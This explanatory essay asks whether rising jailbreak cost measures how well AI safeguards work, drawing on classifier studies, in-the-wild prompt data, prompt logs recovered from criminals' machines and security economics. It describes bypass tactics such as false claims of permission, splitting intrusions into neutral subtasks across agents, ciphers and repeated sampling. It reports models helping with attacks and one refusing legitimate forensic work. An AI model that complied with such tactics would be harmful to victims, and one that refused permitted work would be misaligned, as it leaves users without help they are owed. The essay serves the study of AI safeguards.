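# Does a harder jailbreak mean a safer AI model? Attack cost as a measure of safeguards

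## What does it mean for a jailbreak to be hard?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer technical questions in biology, chemistry and computer security, in some cases better than specialists. A few of those answers would help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets the model to give that help despite the safeguards.

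Early jailbreaks took almost no effort. Users of the first ChatGPT shared a block of text known as "Do Anything Now". A user could add it to almost any forbidden question and get an answer, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank CNAS. Some later models take much more work to jailbreak. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, government testers estimated that the expert effort required rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Whether such a rise makes anyone safer depends on what has become harder and for whom.

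### How developers protect a model

The innermost layer is refusal training. After a model has learned language from a very large body of text, its developer trains it further to decline dangerous requests.

Training leaves gaps, so developers add classifiers, which are smaller, separate AI systems that check conversations for signs of danger. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a version built at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. One classifier checks what the user sends. Another scores the model's answer after each token (a word or piece of a word) and cuts the answer off once the score crosses a threshold. In an automated test, the model with classifiers refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without them. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage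 points.

When a classifier flags a biology question to Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released in June 2026, the system passes the question to a less capable model instead of ending the conversation, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company also sets its classifiers to catch many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this zone a safety margin, because an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only material of little use. The margin also causes unnecessary blocks for honest users.

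The outermost layer deals with accounts. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists warnings and, in severe cases, account termination. It also describes software that summarizes many separate exchanges so that investigators can spot patterns that look innocent one message at a time. OpenAI combines the same three layers in its GPT-6 Astra model and is stricter with accounts it rates as higher risk.

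Sharma and colleagues compare such a stack to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an attack gets through only where the holes line up. The software surrounding the safeguards can also fail. During the team's test, one such fault let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

All of this assumes the developer runs the model on its own servers. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, for anyone to download. Anyone who has the weights can turn off the classifiers and, as the UK AI Security Institute notes, cheaply remove the refusal training.

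### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A jailbreak may unlock one answer or thousands. A universal jailbreak is reusable and works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK institute's testing, Davies likens this kind to a recipe that keeps producing accurate harmful information.

Safeguard designers worry most about universal jailbreaks because an amateur needs help with many questions. Sharma and colleagues argue that a person without training who wants to carry out a complex scientific process has questions at many steps, needs specific answers, and cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. A jailbreak that works on only one question leaves that person stuck at the next step. A universal jailbreak gives them almost the same help as the model would without safeguards.

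Testers define a "universal" jailbreak differently. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic invited 405 people to attack their system, offered up to $15,000, and set ten questions. Nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a set of tests from the research group FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) count a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one domain. An attack that got good answers to eight questions out of ten would meet that threshold but fail Anthropic's contest. Two reports that found "no universal jailbreak" may therefore describe quite different degrees of protection.

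The distinction between narrow and universal jailbreaks had large practical consequences in June 2026. The US government placed export controls on Fable 5 three days after its release, having learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut the model off for everyone until 1 July. Anthropic said that the jailbreak was narrow and that several weaker models could also find the software flaws it exposed. During the shutdown, CNAS described the jailbreak's severity as contested, and there was no common scale for settling the question.

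### Four meanings of "hard"

A tester who calls a jailbreak hard may mean any of four things. Prompt complexity is how long, layered or hard to compress the successful input is, regardless of how hard it was to find. Search cost is the time, skill, queries, computation or money spent finding a working jailbreak. It is close to what security engineers call the work factor, the effort an adversary must spend to break a system. Per-use cost is what the attacker spends each time they use a jailbreak they already have. Required skill limits who can do the work at all, however much time they have. Skill is also part of search cost, but it is worth listing separately because ten hours of a specialist's time and ten hours of a beginner's are different barriers.

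A door key shows how much these kinds of difficulty can differ. Someone who has never seen an intricately cut key may need days and a locksmith's training to make one that fits. Someone who can borrow the same key for five minutes can have it copied at a shop for a small sum. That customer needs no skill, and the copy opens the door in a second. An intricate shape also doesn't prove that the first key took skill to make, because a machine that cut blanks at random and tried each one might eventually produce a very complicated key. If the owner changes the lock every week, the total effort rises, because each copy soon stops working and the thief has to start over.

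In response to the June episode, Anthropic drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity that grades some of these quantities separately. It includes "discoverability", which is how easily an attacker can obtain a technique, and "ease of weaponization", which is how much effort and skill the attacker needs once they have it. A technique that took months of specialist work to find scores zero on discoverability, but it can still score high on ease of weaponization if it works on the first prompt. CNAS proposes a related axis, "diffusion", for how many people can obtain or reproduce a jailbreak, from one sophisticated team up to anyone who can read a published prompt.

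The Anthropic scale also distinguishes skill at handling language models from skill at hacking. This matters for amateurs, who even with a perfect jailbreak may receive ten plausible answers and be unable to tell which two work.

The UK institute measures difficulty in expert hours, which reflect how long one small and very practised group takes to find a jailbreak. Davies called this "a pretty rough metric" and said the team was working on better ones. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack. That is probably right, but a novice who receives a finished jailbreak doesn't need to develop one.

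### What an attack success rate leaves out

Researchers often report a different measure, the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, on which an attack works. These two shares can be very different. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that studies usually count requests, and that researchers choose in each study how many tries the attacker gets at each one.

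Suppose one model gives way on the first try and another only on the tenth. If a test allows ten tries, both models have an attack success rate of 100%. If it allows one, the rates are 100% and 0%. The attack success rate can therefore hide or exaggerate the difference in effort needed to jailbreak the two models, depending on how many tries the test allows.

Chance has the same effect, because models usually pick their words partly at random. The same input may fail on one try and work on the next. If each try independently succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K.

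| Chance of success per try | After 1 try | After 10 tries | After 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

If a safeguard cuts the chance of success per attempt to a tenth, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts. That is hardly an obstacle when a program can send requests for a fraction of a cent each, but it could be a serious one when the attacker may lose an account with every failed attempt. By putting accounts at risk, the outermost layer of protection supports the inner ones.

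Chouldechova and colleagues found this error in a published comparison. An earlier study had reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival, but it counted the best of 392 responses per request for its own attack and only one for the rival. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Repetition may also explain much of the success credited to clever attack design. The team sent undisguised requests to Llama 2, an older model from Meta, 50 times each, on a setting that makes the model's wording highly random. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in another study had reached 88% on the same model, though with a different judge of success.

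Current figures are ambiguous in the same way. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for its predecessor. If failures are random and equally likely on every request, ten tries would get an attacker through on about 59% of requests to Astra and over 99% of requests to the older model. If Astra instead always refuses the same 91.5% and always answers the rest, ten tries gain the attacker nothing. The published percentage is consistent with both cases, even though they require very different amounts of work from an attacker.

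Deciding whether an attack succeeded adds further error. Studies often use another AI model as the judge. If the true success rate is α, the measured rate will on average be (true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1 − α)). The true positive rate is the share of successful attacks that the judge counts as successes, and the false positive rate is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against both of two models, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the answers from each. The measured success rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on the two models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that a developer could build the judge into the defence, block every answer it would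 count as a successful attack, and earn a perfect score.

### Two readings of a rising cost

Suppose that, even allowing for these cautions, jailbreaks for the best-defended models really have become harder to find. On one reading, this keeps harmful help from more people, because most of those who might misuse a model have limited time, money and skill, and each increase in difficulty puts the attempt beyond some of them. Anthropic has built its strategy on this idea. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic conceded that someone will probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. It aimed to make them very expensive to produce and to catch the successful ones quickly through monitoring.

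On the other reading, making a jailbreak harder mainly delays the first success. Once one capable person finds a method and shares it, others need only the effort or money each use takes. Timm and colleagues also warn that people stopped by one model's safeguards could "shop around" for a model that will help them. The record so far gives this reading some support. Davies said that the UK team had broken every model it had tried, and that its methods had grown more sophisticated each time the defenders made progress.

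Safeguards that only delay attackers can still be useful. The UK AI Security Institute describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between when defenders learn of a dangerous capability and when malicious people put it to practical use. Governments and companies can use that time to prepare, so its value depends on how long it lasts and what they do with it. Saying that safeguards provide this time is a more modest claim than saying they keep attackers out.

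If the first reading is right, a leaked jailbreak should soon stop working or require fresh effort from each new user, and amateurs who receive one should struggle to get good answers with it. Automated search should not make the strongest models cheap to break, and an attacker who gives up on them should not be able to find an equally capable model with weaker protection. Evidence for the second reading would include a jailbreak that keeps working for months for unskilled users, a program that can do a week's worth of an expert's searching at the price of a meal, or a poorly guarded model with the same dangerous knowledge. A rise in expert hours per jailbreak doesn't favor either reading, because the first success should take longer under both.

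## Are successful jailbreak prompts getting longer and more complex?

Prompt complexity is the easiest kind of jailbreak difficulty to study, because a researcher needs only the text of a conversation. Public chat logs from 2023 and early 2024 show no clear rise in complexity. However, the UK AI Security Institute, which tests the best-guarded models, reports that they now take "longer, more sophisticated attacks" to jailbreak for certain kinds of malicious request. Both findings can be right, because they concern different models, attackers and requests.

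### Measuring a conversation

Burden, Cebrian and Hernandez-Orallo (2024), in *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models*, proposed two measures of the effort a user puts into a conversation. Both count only the user's side. Conversational length (CL) is the total length of the user's messages, u₁ to uₙ:

CL = L(u₁) + L(u₂) + … + L(uₙ)

Suppose a user asks "What is the capital of France?" and then "What is its population?" The two questions together have 53 characters of 8 bits each, so the conversational length is 424 bits.

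Conversational complexity (CC) measures how much information the messages contain. Formally it is their Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that would produce them. A short program can print a repetitive text, while a random text needs a program about as long as itself. No procedure can compute this quantity for every text, so Burden and colleagues estimate it with a language model. The more easily the model can predict a message from the conversation so far, the less information that message adds:

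CC ≈ −log₂ p(u₁) − log₂ p(u₂ | h₁) − … − log₂ p(uₙ | hₙ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the model gives to a message, and h is everything that both sides wrote before it.

For example, suppose that after the first question about Paris and its answer, the model assigns the words of the second question these probabilities: 1/4 for "What", 1/2 for "is", 1/8 for "its", 1/16 for "population" and almost 1 for the question mark. These contribute 2, 1, 3, 4 and almost 0 bits, so the question has a complexity of about 10 bits. Other messages in the same place would have quite different complexities.

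| Second message | Length | Approximate complexity |
|---|---|---|
| "What is its population?" | 184 bits | 10 bits |
| 23 random characters from a set of 64 | 184 bits | 138 bits |
| "What is its population?" pasted ten times | 1,840 bits | not much more than 10 bits |

Burden and colleagues illustrate the same point with three attacks that all obtain the same harmful answer. The first, a long fictional scene, has a length of 2,224 bits and an estimated complexity of 352 bits. The second, a short string of apparent gibberish, has a length of 128 bits and an estimated complexity of 134 bits. The third, two short messages in plain language, has a length of 504 bits and an estimated complexity of 115 bits. The third worries the team most because almost anyone could write it.

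Across about 40,000 conversations in which people had tried to get harmful output from older models, the correlation between length and complexity was 0.949, so length alone accounts for about 90% of the variation in complexity. Harmful conversations tended to be somewhat longer and more complex than harmless ones, but the two groups overlapped heavily.

The most useful measure of a safeguard would be the complexity of the simplest conversation that defeats it. In this data, the lowest value was 43.7 bits for a model without safety training and 73.5 bits for the most resistant model. These minimums depend on what people happened to type, because nobody can try every possible conversation. The resistant model had only 22 clearly harmful conversations, compared with 1,401 for the model without safety training. The smallest of 22 values will usually be larger than the smallest of 1,401, even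 if the models are equally easy to fool.

Burden and colleagues propose a formula for risk that multiplies each conversation's harm by 2^(−CC), so every extra bit halves its weight. Going from 43.7 to 73.5 bits would therefore cut the risk about a billionfold. The formula assumes that people produce complex messages exponentially less often than simple ones, and the team concedes that real users may not behave this way. One obvious reason they don't is that people copy prompts. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, collected a million conversations with ChatGPT models and found that many of the jailbreak prompts were exact copies of text circulating online. The "Do Anything Now" prompt appeared 2,337 times, from 531 users, almost none of whom can have written it.

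### Two million conversations

Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) conducted the largest study of prompt complexity so far, *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*. They assembled 2,224,629 conversations from six public collections. Nearly 90% came from WildChat and from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of conversations with 25 models on a free website. The rest included chats that users chose to share and records of two red-teaming events at the hacker conference DEF CON. The main analysis used a sample of 103,981 conversations from all six collections.

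The team sorted conversations using software that scores how toxic a text is. A conversation counted as a successful jailbreak if both the user's and the model's words scored above 0.5, as a failed one if only the user's did, and as "normal" otherwise. The full collection had 36,288 successful jailbreaks and 73,941 failed ones.

The researchers then compared the three groups on twelve metrics, including length, variety of vocabulary, readability, how far a text can be compressed and how well a small language model predicts it. They expressed each difference between two groups as Cliff's delta, which is the probability that a random text from the first group scores higher than a random text from the second, minus the probability that it scores lower. A value of 0 means neither group tends to score higher.

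The average difference over all 36 comparisons was 0.016. The largest was in length, at 0.20, which means text from a successful jailbreak was longer than ordinary text in about 60% of pairs. Only two other comparisons passed the team's threshold of 0.15, and in both, successful jailbreaks were less complex than ordinary chat. The two DEF CON events differed more from each other, by 0.45 on length, so the task people are given may affect these metrics more than whether they are attacking the model.

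Creo and colleagues could measure the trend over time only in WildChat, which runs from April 2023 to the end of April 2024. The complexity of users' messages barely changed, even after the models became safer. The toxicity of the models' answers dropped in June 2023 and mostly stayed down, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to an update that OpenAI released that month.

Creo and colleagues conclude that users are "stuck" at a complexity close to that of normal conversation, perhaps because of the limits of human language or thought. They reject the common view of an arms race and expect defenders to be able to stay ahead of everyday users. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) had suggested that complex jailbreaks are rarer because they require more knowledge and sophistication. Creo's team calls the situation fragile, however, because researchers could develop a more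 sophisticated method that laypeople then copy.

### Is human ingenuity the limit?

The flat trend is probably real for the conversations in the sample. The explanation for it is much weaker, partly because of what the study counts as a jailbreak. A polite request for weapon instructions would count as "normal", and an explicit story would count as a successful jailbreak even if the user never had to trick the model. The definition matters because sexual content made up 88.51% of the toxic user messages that OpenAI's moderation tool found in WildChat.

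Many users also faced weak safeguards. Nearly half the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M were with one version of Vicuna, an open model without safety-specific training. In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) report that this model produced harmful text in 13,463 of the 15,925 conversations in which a user wrote something harmful to it, or 85%. For a version of Llama 2 with safety training, the figure was 53 out of 831, or 6%. Users who can get an answer from Vicuna just by asking have no reason to write an elaborate prompt.

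Some failed attempts are also missing. The study includes failures where the user's language was toxic, but failed attempts in neutral language end up among the normal conversations. Someone who gives up and opens a new chat also leaves separate records, so the successful conversation may be short even though the search was long. The researchers read a sample from DEF CON and the shared chats and found mostly general questions and tests of the system, which they thought were probably preparation for later jailbreaks.

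Some attackers never appear in public data. Users of both large collections had agreed to the release of their chats, which someone planning a serious crime would have good reason to avoid. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) points out that model providers hold more representative records, but privacy restrictions keep outside researchers from testing on them. Private attacks can look very different from public ones. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) describes 28 jailbreaks, most of them from government testers and outside testers in Anthropic's bug bounty program. Nineteen use ciphers, and some combine several strategies. Researchers can also learn little from public chat logs about prompts found by machines, which can take few resources to produce and still look random.

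Creo and colleagues also offer a statistical argument for a limit. None of their metrics followed a power law, a kind of distribution in which extreme values are fairly common. But the exponential and lognormal distributions they tested as alternatives have no upper limit either, so extreme complexity can be rare without having a ceiling. Burden and colleagues had seen something like a power law in their own data, though over too narrow a range to be sure.

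Jailbreak prompts got longer among people who wrote them to share. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts averaged 555 tokens, one and a half times the length of other shared prompts, and generally grew from month to month. The longest appeared in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released versions of ChatGPT with stronger security. The earliest family of prompts averaged 426 tokens, while a more sophisticated family that appeared a month later averaged 934. Within this small community, the pattern looks a lot like the arms race that the larger study did not find.

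Even these attackers didn't always need a longer prompt. After the November 2023 update, 71% of the collected prompts worked less than 10% of the time. Shen's team then changed a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, and the success rate of those prompts rose from 48% to 86%. Piet and colleagues saw a similar but slower change. A detector trained on the first month of their data initially missed 0.2% of jailbreaks, and nine months later it missed 5.5%. The attacks had changed enough to get past the detector, but they had not necessarily become more complex.

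This evidence suggests that most chatbot users in 2023 wrote simple prompts because simple prompts were enough. It does not show what they would have written against a much stronger safeguard.

### Prompt logs from criminals' machines

Simple requests still worked in 2026 for many people with criminal aims. Cisco's threat intelligence group, Talos, recovered prompt logs from machines running AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The hackers had accidentally exposed the logs online and mostly used closed models, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Talos published the original account, *Keep going bro, you've got this*, on 4 August 2026.

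Most of the time the user claimed to have permission, and the model complied. The researchers found no sophisticated encoding. Some users said they owned the equipment, and others described the work as a security contest or a bug bounty, in which companies pay outsiders to find flaws. One Chinese-speaking user repeatedly called the work a contest while getting an AI assistant to find ways into live surveillance-camera feeds. Other users wrote the claim of permission into the tool's stored instructions, so it carried over to every later session.

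The cases involve computer crime and security research, including software for flooding websites with traffic, a bulk email operation, theft of passwords and access keys, cryptocurrency fraud and the search for software flaws. The models sometimes refused. One declined to attack a live website without written authorization, and another repeatedly objected to the traffic-flooding project, but only after it had built the basic tool. When a model refused to probe apps on the messaging service Telegram, the user switched to an uncensored model.

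Some of the operations were far more complex than their prompts. The operators of a toolkit called Hephaestus divided each intrusion among more than a dozen AI agents and gave each agent a narrow task described in neutral terms. Cisco Talos found little or no sign of refusals. A researcher who measured those requests one at a time would probably find nothing unusual, because the effort went into organizing the work.

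Cisco Talos doesn't say how many requests were refused, so the logs can't provide a success rate. They also come from people who carelessly left them exposed, and a few of those people seem to have been legitimate researchers. Still, the logs are direct evidence that criminals got useful help from current tools without a clever jailbreak.

A claim of permission is particularly hard to dismiss in computer security. Scanning a server for weaknesses is routine work for its owner but may be a crime for anyone else, and the model usually can't distinguish between them. Refusing can also obstruct legitimate work. During a breach in July 2026, the main cloud model used by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, refused to analyze forensic data, according to Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence*.

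None of the cases Talos describes involve biology or chemistry. The 40-fold rise in expert effort that the UK AI Security Institute measured was for biological misuse, which it calls one of the most heavily defended areas. Davies attributes improvements in safeguards mainly to developers' effort and investment, and says that robustness varies widely between domains and providers. So a hacker getting help by claiming to own a server is poor evidence that the same approach would work on a biology classifier, and even a strong biology classifier would not stop that hacker.

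### What a successful prompt reveals

A short, plain prompt that reliably gets harmful help is strong evidence of a weak safeguard, because anyone could have written it. A long, intricate prompt that succeeds is much harder to interpret, because a simpler, untried one might also work.

Sometimes the simpler attack is just to repeat the request, as Chouldechova and colleagues found with Llama 2. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) sampled 100 responses to each unchanged harmful request, and half of the requests succeeded under the stricter of its two ways of judging answers. It also found that an elaborate approach can look far more successful than it is. Attacks written in less widely used languages succeeded 96.0% of the time when the judge only looked for keywords, but 2.7% of the time under the stricter judge.

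Long conversations raise a similar problem, since every new message also gives the attacker another chance to succeed. *MT-JailBench* (2026) notes that one multi-turn attack may outperform another only because it has a larger search budget. If an attacker succeeds on the twentieth message, the first nineteen may have been necessary preparation or just failed tries.

Nesting, where an attacker puts one technique inside another, is no easier to interpret. In the red-teaming contest that *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) analyzes, most attempts combined several techniques, but two techniques each succeeded 12 times when participants used them alone. People add layers out of habit or because they copied a prompt that already had them. To find out which layers matter, a tester would have to remove them one at a time and give each simpler version the same number of tries. If all the simpler versions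 fail, the tester has good reason to think the safeguard stops that family of simple attacks.

Even that result wouldn't show how much effort the attacker needed. All 28 jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* are templates, some with an added cipher, and applying one to a new question doesn't require a language model. A script may have taken less than a second to produce a prompt that looks like weeks of work.

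## When does security economics treat attack cost as a measure of security?

Judging a safeguard by attack cost therefore requires measuring that cost directly. Security engineers have compared the cost of an attack with the attacker's resources for half a century. Whether they trust the comparison depends largely on how often an attacker can reuse one discovery and whether anyone can be confident of having found the lowest-cost attack.

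### The work factor

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, took the idea of a work factor from physical security. Their rule is to compare the cost of getting around a protection with the resources of a potential attacker. For example, there are 26⁴, or 456,976, possible four-letter passwords. Someone typing one guess every five seconds, nonstop, would need about 26 days to try them all, while a computer trying a million per second would finish in under half a second. The password's work factor therefore means little unless we know who is attacking and with what.

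Saltzer and Schroeder warned that the principle applies only imperfectly to computers. An attacker can't defeat most protections by trying possibilities one by one, and has to wait for a hardware failure or look for a programming mistake. It is very hard to estimate how long that will take. Jailbreaking a model is much more like looking for a programming mistake than like guessing a password, because nobody knows in advance how many prompts would work or where to look for them.

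### The market price of a flaw

Some people credit a December 2001 talk by Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, with starting the field of security economics. Anderson writes in *Security Economics* that the history is more complex, and that the field's first workshop was in June 2002. At that workshop, Stuart Schechter of Harvard proposed using rewards to find out what an attack costs.

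Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, defines the "cost to break" a system as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. A company can put an upper bound on this cost for a rival's product by offering a reward for a working attack. If somebody sells one for $5,000, a criminal could have bought it for the same price, so the cost to break is at most $5,000. To set a lower bound for its own product, the company pays for every new flaw reported and fixes each one until the reports stop. If the reward is still $5,000 at that point, the company can say that breaking its product costs at least that much. Schechter also suggests starting with a low reward and raising it gradually. A tester who can find a flaw cheaply then risks losing the reward to someone else by holding out for a higher price.

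The upper bound is much more reliable than the lower one because somebody produced an attack and accepted $5,000 for it. The lower bound depends on Schechter's assumption that anyone who could find a flaw for less than the reward would try to claim the reward. Some capable people won't know about it, and others will expect someone else to claim it first or will have a better offer from a criminal.

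The same asymmetry affects any measurement of attack cost. A tester who breaks a system with $500 of effort has shown that the minimum cost is at most about $500, allowing for some luck, but a tester who spends $500 and fails has a lower bound only for the method they tried. Suppose 300 independent attempts of one kind all fail. If each had a 1% chance of success, all 300 would fail only about 5% of the time, so the tester can be fairly confident that this kind of attempt takes more than 100 tries on average. But the failures don't show whether a different kind of attempt would succeed much sooner.

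This makes it harder to show that the cost has risen. The UK AI Security Institute reported a 40-fold increase by comparing successful attacks on an earlier and a later model. Each attack gives an upper bound on the minimum cost of breaking that model. The true minimum may have risen more than 40-fold, less than that, or not at all, because testers may have missed an easier attack on either model.

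### Spreading the cost over many uses

Schechter suggests that a system that costs at least $1,000 to break might be strong enough to protect $100 from someone who wants money. A footnote adds an important exception: the attacker must not be able to spread the cost over ten or more thefts. A general version of this condition says that an attack pays if

n × V > F + n × c

Here F is the search cost, c is the per-use cost, V is the value of one use to the attacker, and n is the number of uses. If each use is worth more than it costs, the attack becomes profitable once n exceeds F ÷ (V − c). Otherwise, it is never profitable.

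Suppose each use is worth $500 to the attacker and costs $100, and the search costs $20,000. The attacker makes a profit after 50 uses. If better safeguards multiply the search cost by 40, to $800,000, the attacker needs more than 2,000 uses to make a profit. The average cost per use, including the search, changes as follows.

| Number of uses | Search costs $20,000 | Search costs $800,000 |
|---|---|---|
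| 1 | $20,100 | $800,100 |
| 100 | $300 | $8,100 |
| 10,000 | $102 | $180 |
| 1,000,000 | $100.02 | $100.80 |

The more expensive search would deter someone who expects to use the attack 100 times. It would hardly deter someone who expects to use it 10,000 times, since $180 is still far below $500. Raising the per-use cost from $100 to $500 would make the attack unprofitable for both.

Someone who finds an attack can sell it to several buyers, who each pay only a share of the search cost. Software attackers already do this. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (Allodi, 2017) uses data collected first-hand from a prominent Russian cybercrime market where criminals trade attack tools.

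The risk of discovery often limits n. *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* (Schechter and Smith, 2003) models a thief who uses one undisclosed flaw to rob victim after victim. Each theft carries some risk that defenders will discover the flaw and fix it everywhere. The flaw is worth the expected net gain per theft divided by that risk, because a flaw with a 10% risk of exposure per theft lasts for ten thefts on average. The net gain counts expected punishment as a cost.

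If each theft nets $400, a flaw is worth $4,000 when the risk of exposure is 10% and $40,000 when it is 1%. A thief who spends $20,000 finding the flaw loses money at the 10% risk and doubles it at the 1% risk. Defenders who can't make flaws harder to find can still make the search unprofitable by noticing attacks sooner, because doubling the risk of exposure halves the value of the flaw.

A thief can respond by automating the theft and robbing many victims at once, before anyone can distribute a fix. Schechter and Smith find that the main deterrent is then the risk that each additional victim adds. If every victim's property is worth the same, and each victim adds one percentage point to the chance that the thief loses everything, the thief does best by stopping at about 50. But if all the victims have the same protection, an attack that gets past one will get past the rest, so extra victims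 add very little risk and the thief has little reason to stop.

Most Internet users seem to get through each year unharmed, even though these calculations make mass attacks look attractive. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) argues that many attacks that look easy lose money at scale. An attacker who knows the name of someone's dog can occasionally get into that person's bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. If each name costs $1 to learn, and one account in 10,000 opens and yields $1,000, an attacker who tries a million people spends $1 million to steal $100,000.

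A cost that attackers bear again for each victim can protect people even when any one account is easy to open. Herley, in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, distinguishes attacks whose cost hardly depends on the number of victims from attacks that require work on each one. Attackers of the second kind need unusually valuable victims and a way to identify them. A jailbreak that works as soon as someone pastes it in belongs with the first kind of attack, while one that every user has to rework for every question is more like the second.

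### Adding up different kinds of effort

Some obstacles are hard to measure in money, such as access to a guarded building or knowledge that only a few engineers have. Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of computer products, uses points instead. Evaluators following its manual, *CEM:2022* (2022), score an attack on five factors: the time it takes, the expertise it requires, how much the attacker must know about the product, the window of opportunity, and the equipment. The sum is the "attack potential" needed to carry out the attack.

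The manual gives the example of an attacker guessing a PIN. The PIN must have at least four digits, all different, so there are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 four-digit combinations. The system forbids 14 simple sequences, leaving 5,026. It also locks the terminal after six wrong guesses in a row, but resets the count after five minutes, so a patient attacker can make 60 guesses an hour. On average the attacker needs 2,513 guesses, which take about 42 hours.

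The table below shows scores for this attack and for a hypothetical one that takes an expert up to a month. The last column shows the hypothetical attack's scores after someone has turned it into a free tool that anyone can run in an afternoon.

| Factor | Guessing the PIN | Expert's attack | Same attack as a free tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a week: 1 | Up to a month: 4 | Up to a day: 0 |
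| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Expert: 6 | Layman: 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Restricted: 3 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Moderate: 4 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialized: 4 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 2 | 21 | 1 |

The manual gives a total of 1 for the PIN, but the points it lists add up to 2. Either total is in the lowest band (0 to 9), and a product that such an attack can break fails all five levels of certification. Scores from 20 to 24 count as "High". Until the free tool appears, a product that the expert's attack can break can still earn the second-highest level.

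Common Criteria allows for this. The manual notes that an attacker may need little expertise when other people have built and freely distributed the tools. It also tells evaluators who reuse an older result to check whether new technology has made a known attack much easier. *Scheme Note 22* (2022), from the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security, calls for a new search of public vulnerability databases if the last one was done 30 days or more before the final report.

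The window of opportunity also accounts for changes the defender makes. If an attack takes two weeks and the owner replaces the key every week, evaluators treat the attack as impossible in practice, however skilled the attacker is.

The points are rough. Common Criteria says they are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies. For example, *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, has a separate factor for access to samples of the device. A score of 20 doesn't mean twice as much work as a score of 10. Extending an attack from two weeks to a month adds two points, while needing an expert instead of a layman adds six. The scores are useful for ranking attacks on similar products, but they can't be used in the break-even formula.

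Evaluators also don't have to look for attacks beyond the level they are testing against. A certificate therefore means that they found no attack within reach of an attacker at that level, but it doesn't give the cost of the cheapest attack.

### How many flaws are left, and who is looking

Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) gives a reason to expect the cheapest attack to stay cheap. If a program has a million bugs, and each takes a billion hours of testing to find on average, then any particular bug is nearly impossible to find. But an attacker needs only one, and 1,000 hours of testing will turn up about one.

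Now suppose the defender can do 10 million hours of testing a year. That finds about 10,000 bugs, or 1% of the total, so there is a 99% chance that the defender has missed the one the attacker found. (Anderson's text puts the defender's share at 10%, but the inputs give 1%, which makes the argument stronger.) If the defender fixes all 10,000, the attacker's next search will take about 1,010 hours instead of 1,000.

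Anderson lists some things that could help the defender. If only 1% of the bugs affect security, the attacker needs about 100,000 hours, or 100 helpers. One repair may also remove many bugs that share a cause, and if it removes half of all the bugs, the attacker's search takes twice as long. Designers can also keep the security-critical part of the system small enough for testers to find nearly all its bugs.

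The example is invented, but Rescorla studied real data in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* and could not rule out that people find flaws in a given piece of software at a constant rate over long periods. If the rate is constant, years of repairs have not made the next flaw any harder to find. The number of jailbreaks a developer has fixed is therefore weak evidence of how hard the next one will be to find. A fresh search by capable people is better evidence, and if they need much more time than before, that suggests the developer has removed a whole class of flaws at once.

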